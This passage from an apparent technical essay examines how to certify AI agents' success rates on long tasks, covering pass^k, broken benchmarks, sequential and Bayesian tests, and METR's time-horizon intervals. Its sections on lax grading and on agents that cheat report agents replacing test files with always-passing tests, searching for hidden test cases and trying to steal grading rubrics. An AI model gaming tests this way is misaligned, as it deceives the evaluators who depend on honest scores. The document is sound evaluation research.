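Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly on pass^k. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 58 percent and Kimi-K3 had a success rate of 57 percent. GPT-6 Astra passed 231 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts, compared with only 68 for Kimi-K3. But Kimi-K3 passed 476 tasks at least once, compared with 360 for GPT-6 Astra. A company that needs the same few jobs done correctly every day would prefer GPT-6 Astra. Someone who can check the result and try again might do better with Kimi-K3.

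In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that average accuracy is a poor guide to reliability because it can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails at random. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that consistency and other aspects of reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Consistency is valuable to users but makes testing harder, because the more consistent an agent is, the less testers learn from rerunning a task.

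A claim that an agent "succeeds on 95 percent of long research tasks" should be based on its average success rate across many different tasks. Pass^k measures the chance that an agent succeeds on all k repeats of the same task. A research project consists mostly of different tasks, each done once, so pass^k greatly overstates the chance of completing them all. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 20 repeats of a task 47.5 percent of the time. Its average success rate was 66.5 percent, so it would complete 20 different tasks drawn at random only about 0.03 percent of the time. Pass^k is the right measure for claims about recurring work, such as restarting the same training job every night.

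### Tasks that a perfect agent would fail

All of these calculations assume that the grader is right, but some tasks have incomplete instructions, broken software or a mistake in the answer key. Suppose 2 percent of tasks are broken so that every attempt fails. A perfect agent then scores 98 percent. It passes the 59-trial test for a 95 percent success rate about 30 percent of the time, and the 299-trial test for 99 percent about 0.2 percent of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures doesn't help the agent reach the 99 percent standard, because its recorded success rate is below 99 percent.

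A perfect agent has an 80 percent chance of passing the 299-trial test only if no more than about one task in 1,340 is broken. To measure 99 percent reliability, METR requires label noise, the share of results that are wrong because of the task or its grading, to be far below 1 percent. If faulty tasks capped every model's success rate at 98 percent, METR's method would put every model's 99 percent time horizon at zero.

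Existing benchmarks fall far short of this standard. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix real software faults, and hidden tests check the results. OpenAI created the benchmark by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping the best 500. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported re-examining 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59 percent of them, so at least 16 percent of the benchmark was faulty. In one task, the hidden tests called a function by a name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct repair failed unless the agent happened to choose the same name.

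OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 27 percent broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34 percent. An earlier independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable.

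*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest audit, which covers 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. An AI agent checked the tasks and found major faults in 26 percent of all tasks, 21 percent of agent tasks and 14 percent of coding tasks. The auditing agent also makes mistakes. On three benchmarks with independently compiled lists of faults, only 41 to 58 percent of its findings closely matched a listed fault, although some of the others were real faults that the lists had missed. Even if only half of the flagged agent tasks are really broken, that is still about 10 percent of agent tasks, enough to prevent a perfect agent from being certified at a 95 percent success rate.

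Testers can correct some grading mistakes by examining every failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined a sample of failures from five benchmarks and found that 15 percent had been scored wrongly. In 11 percent the grader had rejected acceptable work, and in 5 percent the task was broken, for example because a website had added a test to block automated visitors. Agents with high success rates have few failures, so checking them all is practical. But checking only the failures creates a bias, because every correction raises the agent's score.

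### Failures that count as passes

A grader that accepts bad work makes an agent look better than it is. If the agent's true success rate is *p* and the grader accepts a share *a* of its failures, the recorded success rate is *p* + *a*(1 − *p*). For example, if the grader accepts half of the failures, an agent with a true success rate of 90 percent has a recorded rate of 95 percent.

A grader that accepts failures raises the error rate of a certification test. An agent with a true success rate of 95 percent should have at most a 5 percent chance of passing 59 trials in a row. If the grader accepts half of the agent's failures, that chance rises to 22 percent. Testers who know that the grader misses half of all failures can compensate by doubling the length of the test, to 119 passes in a row to certify a 95 percent success rate and 598 to certify 99 percent. But they seldom know this share,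 and measuring it requires a set of failures already identified by other means.

Lax grading is easy to build into a benchmark by accident. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 audit, reports that 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks were deliberately impossible and counted leaving the database unchanged as success, so an agent that did nothing would pass all of them. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could find the test files, replace them with a test that always passes, and score 100 percent. OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro found tests that checked too little in 4 and 9 percent of the tasks.

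Bad work can also look finished. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed runs and found that 67 percent would have passed a simpler grader, one that checked only whether the agent ended normally, changed the records at least once, and received no error message from its last action. Only a comparison with the correct final state of the database revealed these failures. Long research tasks often have no correct final state to compare with.

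When a computer can't check the result directly, testers often use another language model as the grader. Like repeated runs, repeated grades of the same answer don't help much, because a model that misjudges an answer once will probably misjudge it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models graded each answer ten times in each of 21 combinations of model and instructions. The ten grades gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent grades, depending on the combination.

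An agent may also pass because it has seen the answer before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from the software's release notes. Such a pass is correct by the benchmark's rules, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would do on new work.

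### Agents that cheat

Some false passes come from agents that exploit the test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating, such as searching for hidden test cases, in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. If cheating at that rate went undetected, an agent with a recorded success rate of 95 percent would have succeeded honestly in only about 80 percent of its runs. A run in which the agent cheats gives no evidence that it could have done the task honestly, though it may have been able to.

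The rate of cheating varies widely between models and tasks, so testers can't subtract a standard allowance for it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the benchmark MirrorCode. The survey also describes elaborate attempts to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate of its time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

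METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating. Several people then review the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary. Running the tasks and reviewing the results usually takes at least one to two weeks per model. To issue a certificate from the 59-trial test, reviewers would need to examine all 59 passes, not just the suspicious ones, because a single undetected cheat can turn a failed test into a certificate. Each pass records work that would take a person at least a day.

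## Statistical methods that need fewer trials, and what they assume

Certifying a 95 percent success rate takes at least 59 long tasks, and certifying 99 percent takes at least 299. Testers can try to run fewer by stopping as soon as the results are clear, counting evidence they already have, or testing short pieces of work instead of whole tasks. Each of these methods depends on an assumption that the test itself does not check.

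### Stopping as soon as the results are clear

If an agent fails four of its first ten tasks, nobody needs dozens more to see that it falls short of 95 percent. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that takes advantage of this, the sequential probability ratio test. Testers name two success rates, here 95 and 99 percent. After each trial they calculate how many times likelier the results so far are at 99 percent than at 95:

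likelihood ratio = (0.99/0.95)^passes × (0.01/0.05)^failures.

The ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 1.042 and each failure divides it by five. To keep both kinds of error near 5 percent, testers certify the agent when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, and stop without certifying it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Otherwise they run another task.

An agent that never fails needs 72 trials to pass, because the likelihood ratio reaches 19 after ln(19)/ln(0.99/0.95) = 71.4 trials. One failure raises that to 112. The agent fails the test if it has two failures in the first eight trials or three in the first 48. A fixed-length test with the same error rates takes 181 trials and allows four failures.

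Wald also gave a formula for the average length of the test. It divides the average logarithm of the ratio at the end by the logarithm's average change per trial. For an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time, that is 2.65/0.0247, or about 107 trials. This estimate is slightly too low because the formula ignores how far a failure can carry the ratio past the lower limit. An exact calculation gives 113 trials, 38 percent fewer than the fixed test needs.

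| Agent's true success rate | Average number of trials | Chance of certification at 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9 percent | 75 | over 99.9% |
| 99 percent | 113 | 97% |
| 97.5 percent | 158 | 54% |
| 95 percent | 79 | 5% |
| 90 percent | 30 | under 0.1% |

Stopping a test early saves many trials when the agent is very good or very bad, but few when it is in between. Some tests run much longer than average, so testers need to budget for the long ones or set a maximum length in advance. Running many tasks at once finishes the test sooner but saves fewer trials, because extra tasks may already have run by the time the test could have stopped.

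Even an agent that never fails needs 72 trials here, compared with 59 in the zero-failure test, because Wald's rule allows an agent to fail a trial and still pass the test. Tests with stopping rules also need at least 59 trials.

*AgentAssay* also uses Wald's sequential test. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 100 per scenario to detect a drop of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate. In experiments with five models, the sequential test used 78 percent fewer trials than a fixed one. Telling a 95 percent success rate from 99 percent is harder, because the gap is only four points and failures are rare at both rates.

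Newer methods produce a bound that stays valid no matter when testers look at the data and decide to stop. They can be explained with a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on the agent passing each trial, at odds that would be fair if its success rate were 95 percent. If the true rate is 95 percent or lower, the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Testers can therefore stop once the gambler has 20 dollars and certify, with 95 percent confidence, that the success rate exceeds 95 percent. A gambler who bets everything on each trial reaches 20 dollars after 59 straight passes but loses it all at the first failure, so this strategy is equivalent to the zero-failure test. A gambler who bets as if the true rate were 99 percent needs 73 straight passes but still has money left after a failure, and takes about 122 trials on average if the true rate is 99 percent.

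*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a certificate of this kind for systems of several agents and shows that Wald's test is a special case of it. In the paper's simulations, it wrongly certified at most 4.7 percent of the time. The trials need not be independent, but for an agent below the standard, the chance of passing the next trial must stay at or below 95 percent whatever has happened so far. Drawing a new task at random for each trial meets this condition, but running one task repeatedly does not, because the results are correlated.

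### Choosing the most informative tasks

Several recent methods reduce the cost of testing agents by running only part of a benchmark. Most favour tasks of medium difficulty. The usual measure of how much a trial reveals about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success. This is 0.25 at 50 percent, 0.048 at 95 percent and 0.01 at 99 percent. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) builds on the same measure and chooses each task based on the agent's results so far.

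Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that earlier agents had passed 30 to 70 percent of the time. This cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70 percent and still ranked agents in nearly the right order. Score predictions were much less reliable. The best method explained 90 percent of the variation in scores when tested by holding out one agent at a time, but only 54 percent when a random fifth of the agents were held out. Certification depends on an agent's score, so a method that preserves only the ranking is of little use.

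*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) found that choosing tasks purely for their information tends to select very hard tasks that resemble one another, which makes the estimate of the overall score less accurate. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead stops each run partway and predicts how it would have ended. Certifying a 95 percent success rate this way would require predictions that are wrong much less than 5 percent of the time, since each failure mistaken for a pass raises the agent's measured success rate.

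The savings reported in this literature were measured on benchmarks that agents often fail. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares 14 ways of selecting tasks, using benchmarks on which the median agent's failure rate ranged from 27 to 77 percent. It also examines how quickly each method finds an agent's failures, which is more useful for ruling out a high success rate than for certifying one.

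### Counting earlier evidence

In a Bayesian test, testers start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about the success rate before the first trial, and update it with the results. Stating a prior lets them calculate the probability that this particular agent succeeds more than 95 percent of the time, which a confidence bound can't give them.

A flat prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After *n* straight passes, the probability that the true rate is above *p* is then

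1 − *p*ⁿ⁺¹.

For a 95 percent probability that the success rate is above 95 percent, *n* + 1 must be at least 58.4, so 58 passes are enough. The exact method needs 59, and it still needs one more trial than this method if the agent fails some tasks.

If the prior includes *m* earlier successes, the exponent becomes *n* + *m* + 1 and the test needs *m* fewer new trials. Suppose an earlier version of the agent passed 40 long tasks in a row. Testers who count those passes in full need only 18 more from the new version. This saves 40 trials but assumes that the two versions are equally reliable, and 18 trials are too few to check that assumption.

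A prior meant to express ignorance can have a large effect too. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice, puts more weight than the flat prior on rates near 0 and 100 percent and reduces the requirement to 38 straight passes. But an agent with a true rate of exactly 95 percent passes 38 tasks in a row 14 percent of the time, nearly three times the error rate that the exact method allows.

Engineers argued over the same problem in the 1990s, when computers were taking over control of aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years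 on average. Finding and fixing faults along the way didn't help enough, because each remaining fault appears less often than the one before. In one program, by their extrapolation, the last fault that needed fixing would alone take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether prior beliefs could make up for limited testing. They showed that if an observer starts with no knowledge of a program's reliability and sees it run for some period without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within another period of the same length. Similarly, under the flat prior, an agent that passes 59 trials in a row has an even chance of passing all of the next 60. A thousand hours of testing could show that a program would typically run a million hours before failing only if the observer essentially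 believed this at the start.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether a developer's record could justify such a belief. If all *n* products made by a method have been good, and the observer began with no knowledge of the method's success rate, the probability that the next product is good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five good products this is 86 percent, but the calculation assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. AI developers have the same difficulty, since a new model may differ from the last in its training, its tools and the mistakes it makes.

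The standards proposed for agents are far less demanding than those for aircraft. Running 59 or even 299 long tasks is expensive but possible, so the warning about priors applies to agents but the conclusion that testing is infeasible doesn't. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system and the resources available for testing. They added that cheap computing had made very long tests practical, which made it more important to ask whether the test judges results correctly. That question also matters more for agents when some benchmark tasks are broken.

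### Assuming as little as possible

Few people can honestly state a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs that an assessor can defend. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that the method reports the least favourable answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. One such partial belief, from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), is 90 percent confidence that a robot's chance of catastrophic failure in a certain state is below one in a thousand.

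Suppose testers will say only that there is a 50 percent chance that an agent's success rate is 99 percent or more. The least favourable prior puts half of the probability at exactly 99 percent and the other half just below 95 percent, where an inadequate agent is hardest to detect. After *n* straight passes, the probability that the agent meets the 95 percent standard is at least

0.5 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.95ⁿ).

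This reaches 95 percent after 72 passes, more than the exact method needs. The number falls to 19 if the testers start with 90 percent belief instead of 50, and rises to 125 if they start with 10 percent. Conservative inference therefore saves trials only for testers who were already fairly confident, and it requires them to state how confident they were.

Some prior beliefs are too vague for test results to strengthen. If the testers say only that there is an 80 percent chance that the agent meets the 95 percent standard, the least favourable prior puts all the probability right next to 95 percent, some of it just above and some just below. No test can tell those rates apart, so their confidence stays at 80 percent however many tasks the agent passes. To learn anything from a clean record, the testers must also assume some chance that the agent is well above the standard.

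The basic version of the method also assumes independent trials. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that even small departures from independence can change the results considerably.

### Testing steps instead of whole tasks

Short tasks are plentiful and easier to grade. If a long task consists of 100 steps, testers might hope to certify the steps and multiply. Suppose every step has the same success rate *s*, the steps are independent, and all of them must succeed. The success rate on the whole task is then *s*¹⁰⁰. For that to be 95 percent, *s* must be 0.95 to the power 1/100, or about 99.949 percent. Putting this into the zero-failure formula gives

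*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / (ln(0.95)/100) = 100 × 58.4 = 5,840 steps.

That is as much work as 58 whole tasks, so splitting saves nothing, as with the four-step task earlier. Doubling the number of steps halves the length of each, but it also halves the failure rate each can have, so testers need twice as many step trials and the total work stays the same. Any gain is in convenience, since testers can draw the steps from existing short tasks.

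The assumption of independent steps matters little here, because even without it the failure rate of the whole task is at most the sum of the failure rates of its steps. Certifying 95 percent success with this bound takes about 5,990 faultless steps, 150 more than with the assumption.

Independence matters far more when a developer relies on a second agent as a backup. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When the two agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the missions in which at least one failed. If two such agents each failed 10 percent of the time, both would fail in about 9.5 percent of missions, compared with 1 percent if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to separately written backup programs for aircraft, arguing that nobody could show by experiment that the programs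 failed independently at the rates required.

Step testing depends most on the assumption that a step is no harder inside a long task than on its own. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next calculation. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got every step of the 24-step chains right in 697 of 800 runs (87 percent). When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 573 of 800 runs (72 percent).

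A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did even worse in this comparison, dropping 31.5 percentage points on the first 48 steps when the chain grew to 96. The biggest cause for both models appears to have been the longer list of numbers in the instructions. These were arithmetic puzzles, and agents working on software might behave differently. But the results show that a certificate based on short tasks can overstate reliability on a long task, even when the short tasks are parts of it.

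### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The step calculation has a continuous version, which Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed as an explanation of METR's results. In this constant failure rate model, an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*),

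where *T* is its 50 percent time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The model predicts that an 80 percent time horizon is 0.32 times as long as a 50 percent one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged that the model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two, but did not make a formal comparison.

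People didn't follow the same pattern. Their success rate was about 50 percent on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, it would have been 0.4 percent at 12 hours, but it was above 20 percent. (Ord's paper predicts 6 percent instead of 0.4, but it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, when it should square it.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the data mix people of different abilities.

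If the model were right, testers could certify a 95 percent success rate on eight-hour tasks using any set of tasks that adds up to 467 hours of human work, as long as the agent failed none of them. For example, they could use 935 half-hour tasks.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*c*)^κ).

Here *c* sets the time scale and κ (kappa) is the shape. A shape of 1 gives Ord's model. With a lower value, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and with a higher value it rises. Hamilton found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this as evidence that agents' failure rates decline during a task. However, the data hardly distinguish the Weibull curve from METR's logistic curve. Each fitted better for seven AI models, and METR later found that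 the two predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about equally well.

The choice of shape has a large effect on how many short tasks can stand in for long ones.

| Weibull shape | Half-hour tasks passed in a row to certify 95 percent on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 309 |
| 0.9 | 709 |
| 1 (constant failure rate) | 935 |
| 1.5 | 3,738 |
| 2 | 14,952 |

Testers who assume a shape parameter of 0.6 would stop after 309 passes. Those passes certify a success rate on eight-hour tasks of only 86 percent if the true shape parameter is 1, and only 54 percent if it is 1.5.

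A success curve can't show which shape is right, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks looks like a falling failure rate. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of failing in each hour of half the tasks and a 1 percent chance in each hour of the rest. It passes 94.5 percent of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant rate, it would pass 64 percent of eight-hour tasks, but it passes 68 percent. Its failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao proves that every Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates. In one simulation with constant failure rates, the fitted shape was 0.53.

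Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations, since runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome when tasks vary widely in difficulty. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no good evidence that failure rates fall within tasks. The estimates suggested that failure rates rise for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, and for three of the five that could be analysed in the newer data. The rise in the newer data disappeared when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times. The finding that rates rise also depends on the assumption that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task, which was not true in Zhao's own experiments.

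Zhao suggests a way to check that assumption that takes little effort. Benchmarks could record whether each run is still correct at preset checkpoints, and include tasks of different lengths that begin with the same work. Testers would still have to run some long tasks to make the comparison.

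## How precisely METR's benchmarks have measured long-task success

Most public evidence about agents on long tasks comes from METR, which has published time horizons for models released since 2019. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time. Certifying a success rate instead requires a lower bound on the success rate at a fixed task length. METR's data can certify a success rate of at least 50 percent on eight-hour tasks if the lower bound on an agent's 50 percent time horizon is above eight hours. The bound METR published for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was too low to meet this condition, but the one for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May was just high enough.

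### From runs to a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people finish in 4 and 16 hours, the task length is √(4 × 16) = 8 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 10.

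METR then connects the model to a scaffold, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the agent several times on each task in a separate test set. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds, and that the models of the day almost always completed tasks that take people a few minutes. METR therefore describes each agent with a curve that falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

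success rate = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *t* is the task length, *h* is the agent's 50 percent time horizon and β is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero, and σ(0) is one half. The formula is easier to read as odds. The ratio of successes to failures is (*h*/*t*)^β, so with a slope of 1, a task half as long would have twice the odds of success. Rearranging the formula gives the time horizon at any other success rate *p*:

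time horizon at rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

For an 80 percent success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80 percent time horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a shallow slope of about 0.6. The resulting curve gives success rates of 81 percent on one-hour tasks, 56 percent on eight-hour tasks and 37 percent on 30-hour tasks.

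Using the logarithm of task length assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that this is roughly true except for tasks between two and 30 minutes long, where difficulty for AI hardly rises with length.

To fit the curve, METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the agent's results most probable. In symbols, it maximises

Σ *w*(*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)),

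where the sum covers all tasks, *S* is the share of runs on a task that the agent passed, *p* is the success rate that the curve predicts, and *w* is the weight of the task. A task from a family of *n* similar tasks has a weight of 1/√*n*. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Until March 2026, METR's program also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve slightly too flat. METR called the penalty a mistake, and removing it lowered the 50 percent time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

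METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling. It draws 80 or so families at random with replacement from the same number in the suite, so some families appear more than once and about 37 percent do not appear. It then resamples the tasks within each family and the runs within each task in the same way, and refits the curve. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of the time horizons fitted over many repetitions.

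Because this method draws whole families first, it does not count eight runs of one task as eight independent trials. But resampling only reuses existing results, so if an agent passed every run of every long task, it would also pass them all in every resample, and the long tasks would place no upper limit on its time horizon. Resamples also cannot include kinds of work that the suite leaves out.

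### How many long tasks there were

METR's first suite, Time Horizon 1.0, dates from March 2025 and had 170 tasks, 14 of which would take a person eight hours or more. Time Horizon 1.1 followed in January 2026 with 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. Only five would take 16 hours or more, and METR notes that none would take more than 30 hours.

The suite's 228 tasks consist of 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from a collection called HCAST, and five research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench. Leaving out the 66 short tasks changes the time horizons by less than 10 percent, so they add little information about long tasks, and the total of 228 overstates the suite's size for this purpose.

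Suppose an agent passes 17 of the 31 long tasks, about the share that the curve for Opus 4.6 predicts at eight hours. If the tasks are independent, the lower bound on its success rate is 39 percent and the upper bound is 70 percent. This result rules out a success rate of 80 percent but does not certify 50 percent. The 31 tasks are therefore useful for showing that a mediocre agent falls short of a high standard, as long as they are a fair sample of the work in question. The five tasks above 16 hours are too few to show much.

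### How wide the intervals were

The table gives METR's estimates for three Anthropic models that were at or near the front when METR added them.

| Model | Date added | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 12 |
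| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 6 |

The first estimate comes from Time Horizon 1.0 and the other two from Time Horizon 1.1. Huckins (2026) explained METR's chart to general readers in *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, and one of the main cautions was the wide interval for Opus 4.5, from about two hours to 20. Cotra, who works at METR, also did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally and wrote that it was very hard to tell different levels of capability apart in that range.

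The upper limits are so high because the best agents no longer failed enough of the long tasks to hold down their estimated time horizons. The newsletter Understanding AI gives this explanation for Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Some resamples leave out most of the long tasks it failed, and the curves fitted to those resamples barely fall. The limits of 55 and 66 hours are also about twice the length of the longest task, so METR has no results at those lengths and the limits depend entirely on the shape of the curve.

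The interval for Mythos Preview is proportionally narrower, but METR did not have more long tasks to base it on. When METR added the model on 8 May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite. The lower limit of 8.5 hours is more trustworthy than the rest of the interval because the suite has tasks in that range. The interval is also two-sided, which makes its lower limit stricter than a one-sided 95 percent bound. On METR's tasks, and assuming METR's curve, the early Mythos Preview therefore succeeded on at least half of eight-hour tasks.

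All of these intervals treat the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in those times, the intervals widened by a further 14 percent.

Because the curve is shallow, the twelvefold range in Opus 4.6's time horizon corresponds to a more moderate range of success rates. With a slope of 0.6, a 50 percent time horizon of 5.3 hours means a success rate of 44 percent on eight-hour tasks, and one of 66 hours means 78 percent. This conversion is rough because the slope also varies between resamples, but it suggests that Opus 4.6 would have fallen short of 80 percent on eight-hour tasks even at the top of its interval. A developer with a rule about 80 percent success could therefore have learned more from these data than the wide time-horizon interval suggests.

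### Whether a few tasks carried too much weight

The tasks with the most influence on a model's 50 percent time horizon are those of about that length. In 2025 the leading models had time horizons of a few hours. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the chart relied on only 14 tasks in the range that mattered, and lists the HCAST tasks of 1.5 to 3.5 hours from which they probably came. (These are different from the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the first suite.)

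Most of the listed tasks are machine-learning engineering tasks or cybersecurity contests in which a player must break into a system and find a hidden string of text. HCAST's documentation describes every task, so a developer that wanted a longer time horizon could produce similar practice problems, or buy them from companies that supply training data, without seeing the test. The essay adds that OpenAI has been open about working on these skills. Such training might be sensible for a company whose customers want better programming tools, but it would raise the model's score on METR's suite by more than its ability on long tasks in general.

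According to the explanatory essay *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a co-author of the time-horizon paper has answered critics of its method and believes its central findings withstand their objections. METR largely agrees with the critics about the number of tasks. It considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction. But it argues that the published intervals already include this uncertainty, because the resampling draws different tasks each time.

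METR also checked whether models do better on tasks they could have seen in training. Statements and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five RE-Bench problems. For most models, removing the public tasks changed the 50 percent time horizon by no more than 5 to 10 percent, and sometimes raised it. For Opus 4.6, the horizon fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

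Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its five problems, Opus 4.5 passed an average of 25 percent of its runs, and Opus 4.6 passed about 97 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. In RE-Bench problems, the agent has to optimise something, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this kind of work outside RE-Bench too. METR concluded that the result probably just shows how much a few tasks can matter.

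That explanation clears Anthropic of cheating but supports the critics' main point, because a handful of problems of one type moved the estimate for the leading model from seven hours to 12, past the eight-hour mark. The comparison also tests only for exposure to published tasks. A model trained on problems that resemble the whole suite would do as well on the private tasks as on the published ones, so the comparison would not detect that training.

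An unlucky choice of tasks distorts the trend in METR's chart less than it would distort a certificate for one agent at one task length. The trend draws on many models and on tasks of all lengths, and an unlucky choice affects successive models in similar ways. The certificate would depend entirely on the tasks near that length.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next large update on 20 November 2026, under a title that describes capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The new suite extends well beyond the old 30-hour limit, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the suite's human times are estimates. When METR earlier timed people on tasks it had already estimated, about 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 40 hours could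 therefore be a 10-hour task. Timing people on tasks this long is expensive, because several of them have to spend a week or more on each task and some will fail.

Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. If this means a 50 percent time horizon of 40 hours, and if the slope is still about 0.6, the model would succeed on about 72 percent of eight-hour tasks, and its 80 percent time horizon would be about four hours. Naam's extrapolation from a capabilities index puts the 80 percent horizon higher, at 8.8 hours or more. Faisal reports that Naam estimated an adjusted 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes in OpenAI's real work, and the benchmark figure was at least 33 times as long. Both estimates are rough and lack confidence bounds, and they fall on either side of eight hours, so it is unclear whether the best agents have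 reached 80 percent on eight-hour benchmark tasks.

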